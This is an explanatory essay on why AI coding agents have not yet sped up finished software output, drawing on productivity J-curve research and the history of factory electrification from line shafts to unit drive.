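# How Long Automating Craft Knowledge Work Takes to Change the Work Around It: The Case of Software Development

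## Craft knowledge work and how software is made

Craft knowledge work is skilled mental work that people do case by case, using judgement they have only partly written down. Lawyers do it when they draft an unusual contract, and programmers do it when they extend an accounting system. Machines have taken over more of this work in software development than in any other field. Many companies now use coding agents, which are AI systems that complete software tasks by editing files, running programs and correcting their own errors. In April 2026 Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code. The AI company Anthropic reported a share of over 90% for September but did not define what the figure counts, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió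 más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

The supply of finished software has grown far less than the supply of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and found that adopting AI tools raised their output of code many times more than their output of finished versions. A machine can now do the central skilled step, yet the rest of the process does not speed up at once. Factory owners saw a similar delay a century ago, when they bought electric motors and waited decades for the large gains. Explaining the delay in software requires first understanding the kind of work programmers do and the steps that surround it.

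### What counts as craft knowledge work

Craft knowledge work has three features. Each job differs from the last, so nobody can finish it by repeating earlier steps. Workers must judge what to do and when the result is good enough. And much of the skill is unwritten knowledge of systems and customers that people gain through experience. For example, a programmer who has to change how a ten-year-old payroll program handles sick leave must find out how the program stores dates and choose between a quick repair and a thorough one. It also helps to know that the finance department copies one of the tables every Friday night, a fact nobody wrote down.

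Some developers describe their trade in just these terms. Stack Overflow's opinion essay *In an AI world, the most valuable developers* compares experienced programmers to woodworkers, who know what makes a chair sturdy because they have made one. In the essay, Mike Swift of Major League Hacking, an organisation for student programmers, says a developer's value lies in "knowing what to build, why to build it". Scott Hanselman of Microsoft adds a useful qualification by distinguishing between making a prototype and shipping a secure banking platform that people trust with their data. Both are programming, but the banking platform demands much more judgement. The essay is evidence only of how people in the trade see their work.

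Routine clerical work is not craft knowledge work. A clerk who enters suppliers' invoices into a ledger sees new names and amounts every day but follows the same procedure, which a new colleague can learn from a manual. Programmers can turn a procedure written down that fully into ordinary software, and in many offices they did so long before today's AI systems.

Manual craft is more similar. Cabinetmaking has all three marks but differs in its product. A cabinetmaker who has made a good chair must still make the next one, though practice makes the work faster, while a programmer who has written a good routine for sorting names can copy it. Copying takes almost no effort, so the programming that remains is the part that is new each time. Machines that repeat one motion, which transformed many manual crafts, therefore have little to do in programming.

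Tax preparation is hard to classify under this definition because the work varies so much by client. When the client is an employee with one salary, the preparer moves figures from one form to another under published rules, which consumer software has long been able to do. A preparer working for the owner of a business with income in two countries has to draw out facts the client did not think to mention, decide whether a car is a business expense, and guess what the tax authority will accept. Since one occupation can include both kinds of work, the definition applies to jobs rather than occupations, and it applies by degree. Programming also includes some routine work.

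Translation has all three marks of craft knowledge work: no two texts are alike, choosing words takes judgement, and few translators could write down their sense of tone. Yet a machine that translates a private letter well saves nearly all of the time at once, because the reader can use the result as it is. New code usually has to work with code that other people wrote, and others have to check it, distribute it and repair it. The three marks explain why the central step was hard to mechanise, but not why the whole process stays slow after a machine can do that step. To explain that, one has to look at interdependence, a relation between tasks in which changing one forces changes in the others.

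### One feature from request to maintenance

The software lifecycle runs from deciding what to build, through coding, review, testing and release, to maintenance. Suppose a company sells an invoicing program to small firms, and several customers ask for a way to download a year of invoices as one spreadsheet.

A support employee records the request in the issue tracker, a shared list of tasks and faults. A product manager, who decides what the program should do next, compares the request with the other entries and picks it. The next person receives an issue, which is a few sentences about what customers want.

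Those sentences leave questions open. Does "a year" mean the year of the invoice or the year of payment? Are cancelled invoices included? Can every employee of a client firm download the file, or only the owner? The product manager and a developer settle such points in a specification, a written statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to check the result against. On many teams the specification is a few lines added to the issue, and the developer decides the remaining points while coding. This saves time as long as the developer also knows the customers.

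The next step is writing the code, and Demirer and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The developer opens a branch, a separate copy of the code, to work without disturbing colleagues, then writes the export function and tries it out. Along the way, the developer records commits, which are bundles of related changes with a short description that the team can later reverse. When the feature seems complete, the developer opens a pull request, which submits the changes for others to check before they join the main version.

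In code review, someone other than the author, usually another developer, checks a proposed change. The reviewer reads it and asks what happens when a client has 200,000 invoices, because the server would run out of memory. The author rewrites that part, the reviewer reads it again and approves it, and one of them merges it into the main version. Reviewers have work of their own, so a change can wait much longer than it takes to read. Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) that review times rose after firms adopted AI agents.

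Automated tests are small programs that run the software and compare its behaviour with the expected result. Teams commonly set them to run when someone opens a pull request, so they overlap with review, and again after the merge. They can catch a missing column within minutes, but not a problem that nobody thought to test for.

A release is a version of the software that the company makes available to users. A release engineer, or on a small team one of the developers, packages the merged changes with a version number and a list of what is new, and decides when to release them. A company that runs the program on its own servers may release several times a day, while one whose customers have to approve each update may release four times a year. On that slower schedule, a feature that took two days to write can wait two months to reach users.

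Maintenance starts when people use the software. A customer in Germany reports that the amounts are wrong. The cause is that German spreadsheets expect a decimal comma, while English ones expect a decimal point. The support employee opens a new issue, and the sequence begins again.

One of these people spent part of the time writing the code. Each of the others depends on receiving an issue, a specification, a pull request or a release in an agreed form. This lets them work without constant discussion, but it also makes each person's workload depend on what the others produce. If the developer submits five times as many pull requests, the reviewer has five times as much to read and the product manager has to find five times as many requests worth fulfilling.

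### Three generations of AI coding tools

AI tools were first used for the coding step in this sequence and have since spread to the steps around it. Demirer and colleagues distinguish between autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone.

Autocomplete came into wide use with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates Copilot to June 2021, when GitHub, a platform where many developers store and share code, opened a preview to a limited group. Copilot reads the code around the cursor and proposes the next lines or a whole function. The developer accepts, changes or ignores the proposal, and remains the author of every file. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT followed in November 2022. They could explain an error or draft code, but at first developers had to copy the result into their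 own files.

Programmers tried to go further in 2023 with tools such as AutoGPT, which could already write files and retry after a failure, but the language models of the time could not sustain the work. On SWE-bench, a test in which a system must repair real faults taken from twelve public software projects, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks in October 2023. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) reports that the top score on a subset of those tasks had reached 78.4% by April 2026. The subset leaves out unclear and unsolvable tasks, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but this difference explains little of the rise. Part of the rise came from giving models better tools to search, edit and test code. One such set of commands, SWE-agent, brought the score to 12.5%.

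From early 2025, more developers began using coding agents under live supervision. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) compares this loop to how a human programmer edits, runs and debugs code. The developer watches, approves or rejects changes, and remains responsible for adding them to the main version.

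Agents that work alone arrived in mid-2025. GitHub introduced one on May 19. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote computer, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and submits its commits in a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies the developer, who can ask for revisions or merge the result. The boundary between supervised and unsupervised use has blurred because products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in either mode. Unsupervised work soon became common. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents produced over six months.

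The table follows the scheme of Demirer and colleagues and gives the part that each generation plays at successive stages.

| Tools | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Speeds up the developer's own writing of code | No part | No part |
| Agents supervised live | Write and edit, while the developer checks | Help the developer, for example by summarising changes | No part |
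| Agents working alone | Write and edit, with or without a human check | Produce both, with or without a human check | No part |

The scheme begins with the first line of code, so it leaves out requests and specifications. Its blanks describe how developers generally used the tools, not a technical limit. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* also lists specialised agents for working out requirements, debugging and testing, while noting that the most widely used products default to general-purpose models. A company that wanted AI at every stage could already assemble the tools for it in 2025, but few stages other than coding had a product that fitted into existing work as easily as a coding agent did.

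### Retrofit and redesign

That ease of fit matters because a company can adopt a coding agent in two ways. A retrofit replaces an old tool with a new one and leaves the rest of the process as it was. For example, the invoicing company gives its developers agents and sends the resulting pull requests to the same reviewers, for the same quarterly release. A redesign removes, reorders or reassigns steps to suit the new tool. In that case, the company has people approve the specification and the tests before an agent starts, and no longer has them read every low-risk change line by line.

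How advanced the tool is does not determine which of the two a company has carried out. GitHub's unsupervised agent is far more capable than autocomplete, yet it takes in an issue and delivers a pull request, just as a human developer does, so a team can adopt it without changing the work before or after. This makes a retrofit easy to try and undo, which probably helps explain why agents spread so fast.

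Bhati similarly distinguishes a lifecycle that AI assistants merely accelerate from an "agentic" one. In the agentic lifecycle, people state what they want and an agent drafts the specification. Agents propose designs and a person selects one. Other agents write tests, sort incoming bug reports and draft fixes. People keep the final approval before anything reaches users. Teams plan in tasks that take an agent minutes or hours, instead of in two-week blocks. Bhati drew this account largely from industry frameworks, so it reflects what practitioners propose rather than what firms have measured. The redesign is also cautious, because it keeps the phases from requirements to maintenance in their old order and has agents take over roles within each.

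Going further would require more people to cooperate. In the invoicing company, a developer can start using an agent in an afternoon with at most a manager's consent. To replace line-by-line review with an approved specification and a set of tests, the company needs the product manager to write in much greater detail, the reviewers to trust a different kind of evidence, and whoever answers for faulty invoices to accept the new arrangement, all at about the same time.

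## Three delays between a new tool and higher output

The time it takes to get that agreement is only one of the delays between a new tool and higher output. People who ask how long a technology takes to bring benefits often have one delay in mind without saying which. The table separates three, using the invoicing company as the example.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | In the invoicing company |
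|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption delay | Someone has a working version of the tool | Most of those who could use it do so | Most developers give tasks to a coding agent |
| Redesign delay | An organisation uses the tool | It has redesigned its process to suit the tool | Approved specifications and tests replace line-by-line review of low-risk changes |
| Payoff delay | The new arrangement is in place | Higher output appears in company accounts or national statistics | Customers get more features a year from the same staff |

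The payoff delay exists because people have to get used to a new arrangement, repair its faults and find buyers for the extra output.

People can give very different answers about how long computers took to raise output. American businesses began buying them in the early 1950s, and the country's productivity growth picked up strongly only in 1995, so an economic historian can say about 40 years. A manager whose firm bought computers in 1987, rearranged its warehouse around them and saw results in 1992 can say five. Both answers can be right, because the historian counts from the first machines to a change in a national statistic, while the manager counts within a single firm and leaves out the adoption delay.

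The two figures can differ this much even if no firm is slow to benefit after buying the tool. If every firm needs five years from purchase to higher output, and purchases are spread evenly over 35 years, the middle firm reaches higher output after 22.5 years and the last firms after 40. It is hard to judge a forecast for AI without knowing its starting event, its end event and whether it concerns a firm or a whole economy.

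### How fast tools spread

Some of the longest measured delays are in adoption. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies.

The 45 years are the average delay before a technology arrives in a country, not the time until most people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies and 139 countries, found an average lag of 42 years, and explained what the lag measures. When telephone lines relative to national income are plotted over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some lie further to the right and some lie lower. A curve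 lies further to the right if telephones arrived later, and the size of that shift is the adoption lag. A lower curve means that the country used telephones less intensively after they arrived.

The lag therefore ends when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, while falling further behind in how much they use it. The lag is also an average over rich and poor countries, so it is an unreliable guide for the country where a technology first appeared.

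Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, spread quickly among individuals. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of people in the United States reported using AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched. Personal computers and the internet had spread more slowly at comparable stages.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census data showing that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries at about the same time, 69% of businesses reported using it, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the difference probably comes from firm size, because most firms are very small and a simple count gives them the same weight as large ones. Both figures can also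 include firms where only a couple of people occasionally use a chatbot. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and called adoption "widespread but shallow". The adoption delay in the United States lasted about three years if it ends with occasional use by individuals, but it is still under way if it ends with regular use in most firms.

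### What computers paid after one year and after seven

Redesign is harder to date than adoption because there is no register of reorganisations. But researchers can measure the redesign and payoff delays together by following firms after they buy a technology. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) did this for computers, using data on 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the extra output roughly covered the cost of the computers. Over five to seven years, the computers' contribution to output was up to five times greater.

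An earlier version of *Computing Productivity* (2000) describes the design in detail. It covers about 600 firms, so its numbers are slightly different. A market research company had surveyed some 25,000 business sites and valued the computer equipment at each. Brynjolfsson and Hitt matched these values with the firms' accounts. For each firm, they calculated how much output had grown beyond what additional labour and ordinary equipment would explain. Then they tested whether this remainder was larger in firms whose stock of computers had grown more. They repeated the test for growth over each period from one to seven years.

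The test yields an output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more computers. Computers cost these firms about 1% of the value of their output, so an elasticity of 0.01 means that computers added just enough output to cover their cost. In one set of estimates, the elasticity was 0.009 when measured over one year and 0.044 when measured over seven. For the average firm, which produced about $1 billion of value a year, 10% more computers was associated with about $0.9 million more output a year on the one-year estimate and $4.4 million more on the seven-year estimate.

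Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute this to firms reorganising in the meantime. They cite a wholesaler that installed a computer system to manage its stock and then changed how it handled goods. Its productivity grew by more than 9% a quarter. The firm held much less stock of each product but offered more products, so its total stock hardly fell. An analyst who looked only at that total would have missed much of the gain.

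Another possible explanation is that thriving firms may buy more computers. If so, one might expect research spending, which thriving firms can also afford, to show the same rising pattern, but it did not. However, when Brynjolfsson and Hitt re-estimated the effect using only the part of computer spending that they could predict from factors such as energy prices and the firm's older equipment, the short-run estimates were higher, which weakens the contrast with the long run. In a related analysis, most of the rise came within the first three years. Their count of computers also left out software and technical staff, so some of the long-run gain had to cover those costs.

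The "five to seven years" figure is a loose guide. The data cover eight years, so the longest possible interval is seven, and the gains may have kept growing after that. The figure also comes from large firms that already had computers in 1987, decades after the first businesses bought them.

### The productivity J-curve

A firm in the middle of a reorganisation can look less productive than one that never started. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use this observation to develop a theory of national statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The J-curve is a dip and later rise in measured productivity, which occurs because statisticians do not count early spending on reorganisation as investment. Syverson explains it plainly in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

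A company that adopts a technology as versatile as electricity or the computer has to train staff and work out new procedures. Suppose ten employees spend a year on this. Statisticians count their hours as labour. The employees produce a better-organised company, which is an investment just as a new office building would be. But statisticians count the building as output and not the reorganisation, so recorded output per hour falls even though nobody has become worse at their job.

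Later the error reverses. The new procedures help the company produce more, and statisticians count all the additional output. But they never recorded the procedures as capital, so the company seems to produce more from the same inputs, and statisticians overstate its productivity growth. On a graph, the dip and the rise look roughly like a J.

For example, a company that makes 100 units a year might adopt a tool that raises output by 5% for the same effort. For the first two years, it puts a fifth of its effort into reorganising. The remaining effort would have produced 80 units a year without the tool, and produces 84 with it. From the third year, everyone returns to ordinary work, and the new arrangement raises output to 130 units a year.

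| Year | Output | Running total compared with 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | −16 |
| 2 | 84 | −32 |
| 3 | 130 | −2 |
| 4 | 130 | +28 |

At 30 units a year, the company takes just over a year to recover the 32 units it lost. An analyst who visited in year two would have found a new tool and output down 16%. If statisticians had counted the reorganisation as an investment worth the 21 units it displaced, they would have recorded 105 units and no dip in output.

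With a retrofit, the same company would have made 105 units a year from the first year. The redesign produces 42 fewer units than that over two years and then 25 more a year, so it needs about 20 months after the reorganisation to catch up. A manager who is judged on this year's figures has good reason to prefer the retrofit. The choice also depends on a guess about how much the redesign will raise output. If it reached only 110 units a year, catching up would take more than eight years.

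In real economies the mismeasurement can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, with the hidden investments around computer hardware and software included, total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in the official measures. Syverson writes that for some earlier technologies, productivity was understated for well over a decade.

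Because the dip can last so long, it can be used to excuse any disappointing technology. Someone could explain a fall in productivity as investment and a later rise as the payoff. Syverson's essay is open to this objection because he argues that even persistently slow measured growth during broad adoption would not show that AI has no effect. The economist Torsten Slok was more guarded, writing "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI" and then "Maybe not" in a note that Fortune (2026) quoted in February.

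Economists had the same argument about computers. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, listed three explanations for the weak productivity figures: statisticians were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the transition was real but slow and costly. All three fit the same figures while a transition is under way. David, an economic historian, favoured the third explanation and thought such transitions typically take decades. But he also wrote that the gains were "neither assured" nor automatic, because firms can spend years on arrangements they eventually abandon.

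Data on individual firms can separate them better. The J-curve requires firms to spend heavily on reorganisation during the dip. If output disappoints and surveys find little such spending, hidden investment cannot be the reason. The theory also requires the spending to pay off. If, after, say, seven years, firms that reorganised around a tool still produce no more than similar firms that only bought it, that counts strongly against the J-curve for that tool. Anyone who invokes the J-curve should name such a period in advance, because otherwise they can always extend it.

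In the J-curve theory, output dips while firms invest in changes such as better specifications, checking and oversight. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the theory loosely. It places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the curve on the grounds that firms have adopted the tools but lag behind in these areas. A firm that has not begun to make these investments has carried out a retrofit, and its disappointing output gives no reason to expect a later rise.

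### AI in the national figures

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, according to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group. Productivity is therefore not in a dip at present. If the faster growth lasts for a decade, income per person will be about 7% higher than it would have been at the 2010s rate. Growth was faster still during the boom of 1995 to 2004, at nearly 3% a year.

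AI probably did not start the acceleration, which began before ChatGPT existed, when spending on AI was still small. The acceleration coincided with a wave of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that it mostly reflects earlier factors and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. AI may have begun to contribute since then.

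Comparing industries gives only weak evidence that AI has raised productivity growth. Syverson found that sectors with more AI use had a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but the link was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. It became much stronger when he left out retail, which uses little AI and improved a lot, though he warns against dropping a case because it is inconvenient. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) also found faster growth in industries that use more AI. But a few industries accounted for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of it.

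Brynjolfsson is more confident. In February, Fortune reported, he wrote that the productivity take-off from AI was finally visible, citing a revision that cut 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000. Fewer workers for the same output means higher productivity, but the cause is not clear from the revision. Executives, too, see larger gains than researchers can find in measures such as revenue. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed think an AI boom may "only become clear in retrospect", Fortune (2026) reported in May. Similarly, in January 2000, about five years into the computer boom, David described optimistic economists as still waiting to see whether it was real.

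AI can also raise national output before it makes anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the US economy without the boom in data centres. He estimated that building them has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because most of the equipment is imported. Including the extra spending that results from the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%. Both effects come from spending, so they would occur even if the data centres never made anyone more productive. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and called the evidence for them "debatable and not large".

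*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his rough guess in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov disagrees and finds that none of the growth in 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity.

Furman bases his guess on three kinds of firm. Some have many people working out how to use AI, but the extra hours have not yet raised output. Most have not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a lot. An average across all these firms can hide large changes in some of them. If firms were all the same size, and a tenth became 10% more productive, another tenth became 5% less productive while reorganising and the rest did not change, national productivity would rise by only 0.5%.

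## Factory electrification: new motors in old layouts

The electric motor is the best-known case of a long delay between a new machine and higher output. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, but productivity in their factories did not surge until the 1920s. Paul David, the economic historian who expected a slow transition to computers, compared it with electrification in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) (a dynamo is an electric generator). In David's account, owners got the full benefit of motors only after they rebuilt their factories around them.

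### One engine for the whole building

In 1900 steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for factory machinery. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how that power reached the machines. A single engine turned the line shafts, iron or steel bars about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceilings to the floors above. Longer shafts wasted more power, so a compact building with several floors suited the system better than a wide one.

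Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, so materials often had to double back. The belts blocked the light and left almost no room for overhead cranes. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

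### Three ways to install a motor

In electric line shaft drive, a large motor replaced the engine and turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The building and the path of the materials did not change, and a broken shaft still stopped as many machines as before.

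This retrofit was sensible because it let the Taftville mill draw power from a dam some distance upriver, and the owners had to change only the power source of a system they knew. In small workshops, electricity was also usually cheaper than a small, inefficient steam engine. A shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

Group drive gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting, spread over perhaps 40 departments. Shafts no longer had to line up with a central engine, so owners could place departments where they liked. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power from one engine. Machines for related operations could now stand together, and a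 breakdown stopped one department instead of the whole plant. Within each department, though, machines still had to be lined up along a shaft.

Owners could also switch off a department that had no work. They typically burned 20 to 25% less coal after changing to group drive. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1% of total cost.

Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. They could build on a single floor, with a lighter roof and skylights, and run cranes anywhere. A failed motor stopped only one machine. Owners could also extend the factory without rehanging shafts. Devine cites a case study by the historian E. B. Kapstein, which found that this was the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut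 changed over.

However, unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as shared motors did. The machines in a group rarely all reach peak load at once, so a shared motor has to meet little more than their average load, while a motor for a single machine has to meet that machine's peak.

Savings on power alone gave factory owners little reason to pay for electric drive, but some manufacturers valued its other benefits. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed it even if it had needed several times the power. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and manufacturers with disappointing results had less reason to report them. But even a third of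 that gain would have been worth more than a factory's entire fuel bill.

### Twenty years of motors before the surge

The table, calculated from figures Devine collected for US manufacturing, shows how late the gains came. Mechanical drive is the power that turns machinery.

| Period | Electric share of mechanical drive | Hours worked | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | From under 5% to 25% | +39% | +86% | +58% |
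| 1909–1919 | From 25% to 53% | +25% | +71% | +41% |
| 1919–1929 | From 53% to 78% | −5% | +8% | +64% |

In the first two decades, factories produced more mainly by using more labour and much more capital. In the 1920s they produced 64% more with hardly any more of either. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured output relative to labour and capital combined. This ratio grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the surge was widespread.

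Before the 1920s, motors often added to a factory's capital without replacing much of it. In 1909 manufacturers still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, increasingly with steam. An owner who introduced group drive in an old building might keep the boiler and engine, buy a generator, wiring and motors, and still hang shafts from the same ceiling. If a factory with $100,000 of capital spent $10,000 on the new equipment and its output rose by 2%, its capital per unit of output would rise by about 8%.

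Such duplication can explain only part of the national trend. Output per unit of capital had already fallen by 30% between 1879 and 1899, when factories had few motors. The reversal in the 1920s is better evidence that electricity mattered. Output per unit of capital rose in 15 of 17 industry groups in that decade, after falling in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. David and Wright found that these gains were correlated with electrification across industries.

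Growth in motor capacity also supports this. From 1889 to 1919 the power capacity of factories grew no faster than their capital, but in the 1920s it grew by 47% while capital grew by 8%. Devine attributes this mainly to unit drive, which needs much more motor capacity.

### David's explanation, premise by premise

As David and Wright set it out, the explanation for the delay has four premises:

1. Cheaper power was a minor benefit. The large gains came from a new layout, which required unit drive.
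2. A new layout usually required a new building.
3. Most owners had factories that still worked, and it did not pay to replace them early.
4. National productivity grows fastest only after more than half of production has changed over.

If all four hold, a surge should come decades after the first motors, even if every owner acts sensibly.

The fuel cost figures support the first premise, but layout depended less strictly on unit drive than it implies. David wrote in 2000 that group drive added capital without leading owners to reorganise the factory. Devine, however, describes new factories from the 1890s, such as Keating's, where owners used group drive to reorganise considerably. Both accounts can be right if owners using group drive reorganised in new buildings but only duplicated equipment in old ones. In that case, some owners could have had part of the gains about 25 years before the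 surge.

The second premise may understate what had to change. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, owners also had to recruit, train and pay workers differently, because unit drive gave workers more autonomy. The article suggests that some owners may have struggled to imagine the new factory. The engineer H. C. Spaulding made a similar complaint in 1891, when most manufacturers saw electricity only as a way to bring power to the building.

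The fourth premise rests on arithmetic. Suppose a new layout halves the cost of production. Average cost falls by 5%, from 100 to 95, as the layout's share of production rises from zero to 10%, but by about 7%, from 70 to 65, as its share rises from 60% to 70%. New methods also tend to gain share fastest around the halfway mark, when many owners have seen them work and many have yet to switch. The largest yearly gains should therefore come soon after that mark. Motors reached half of mechanical drive in about 1919.

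David warned that such a match in timing may be a coincidence. Also, the premise concerns reorganised factories, but the 1919 figure counts all motors, including those that turned old shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used unit drive. Devine inferred from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. This inference is reasonable, but it gives only a rough date for the halfway mark.

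### What else changed in the 1920s

David and Wright attribute the surge to changes in the labor market and high investment as well as to motors. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year had come to the United States. The war interrupted this flow, and new laws then ended it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Investment in new plant was also high, but the capital stock grew by only 8% over the decade, so much of that investment must have replaced old plant.

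Output per worker and output per unit of capital both rose, and industries with large gains in one tended to have large gains in the other. Expensive labour alone does not explain this pattern. It would have led owners to buy more machinery for each worker, which raises output per worker but tends to lower output per unit of capital. A change that made whole factories work better fits the pattern, and unit drive is a good candidate. High wages may well have hastened its adoption by giving owners a stronger reason to rebuild.

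Other inventions could have had the same effect. Henry Ford's assembly methods, machines for moving materials, and continuous chemical processes all spread quickly in the 1920s. David and Wright treat these as subordinate parts of electrification, partly for simplicity and partly because they consider electric power the more pervasive technology. But they note that machines for moving materials did not require electrification. Ford's Highland Park plant used both group and unit drive, so an owner could adopt much of the new flow of work without giving every machine its own motor. The 5% growth rate is therefore an upper limit on what unit drive contributed, and its actual share is unknown.

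### Tests in other countries

If unit drive was a major cause, productivity should also have accelerated in other countries that adopted it. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) looks at Britain and Japan. In British manufacturing, productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every industry group. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2% a year to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back to 2.2%.

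Growth rose much less abruptly in Japan than in the United States, where it jumped from 0.2% a year in 1909–1919 to 5.3% in the following decade. David and Wright suggest that the war delayed American investment in unit drive and left factories with more to catch up on afterwards. If so, part of the American surge reflects that backlog rather than the time a reorganisation takes.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, are more sceptical. The theory holds that a general purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, should eventually raise productivity growth. They measured the electricity that manufacturers used per worker in five countries. Electricity use followed similar paths in Britain, France, Germany and Japan, well behind the United States, but productivity growth differed among the four. It picked up in Britain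 and Japan over the interwar years as a whole. In France it was fast in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s. In Germany it was 2.1% a year before the First World War and 2.8% from 1925 to 1938, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Output per worker tended to grow faster in industries where electricity use per worker grew faster, but the correlation was only 0.22, so differences in electrification could account for about 5% of the variation in productivity growth. The correlation was 0.57 when they used a measure that combined growth in capital and efficiency, but an expanding industry would buy more equipment and electricity anyway.

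These results count against the idea that electricity raises productivity wherever it spreads. They are weaker evidence about reorganisation, because electricity use does not show how a factory is laid out. A plant can use a great deal of power by running an electric furnace or by turning old shafts with a large motor. Five years that include a severe slump are also a short period in which to look for the effect. But defenders of David's explanation cannot rely too heavily on the point about layout, because if only reorganised factories count and nobody knows which factories those were, no industry figures could refute the explanation.

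The American case is less disputed. Ristuccia and Solomou report that Alexander Field, an economic historian who doubts the general theory, accepts that electricity raised productivity in US manufacturing during the 1920s. They also see an acceleration in American productivity, but consider the lasting part mild compared with the large swings of the 1920s and 1930s.

### Waiting for buildings, power and machines

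The lack of data on drive systems also prevents an exact division of the delay between reorganising factories and waiting for old ones to wear out, but the dates allow a rough one. For about the first ten years, few owners could have adopted unit drive, because most motors had less than one horsepower until 1885 and the cheaper, simpler alternating-current motor went on sale only in 1892. By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large machines, yet it became the most common system only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Owners therefore had 15 to 20 years in which they could have switched, but most did not.

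David and Wright attribute the slow adoption largely to the fact that existing factories were still serviceable. Devine partly supports this, reporting that power companies found it easier to sell to firms building new plants than to firms with their own generators. In Japan, by comparison, many small weaving workshops had never had steam engines and went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors. By 1930 Japanese industry was further along in electrification than American industry.

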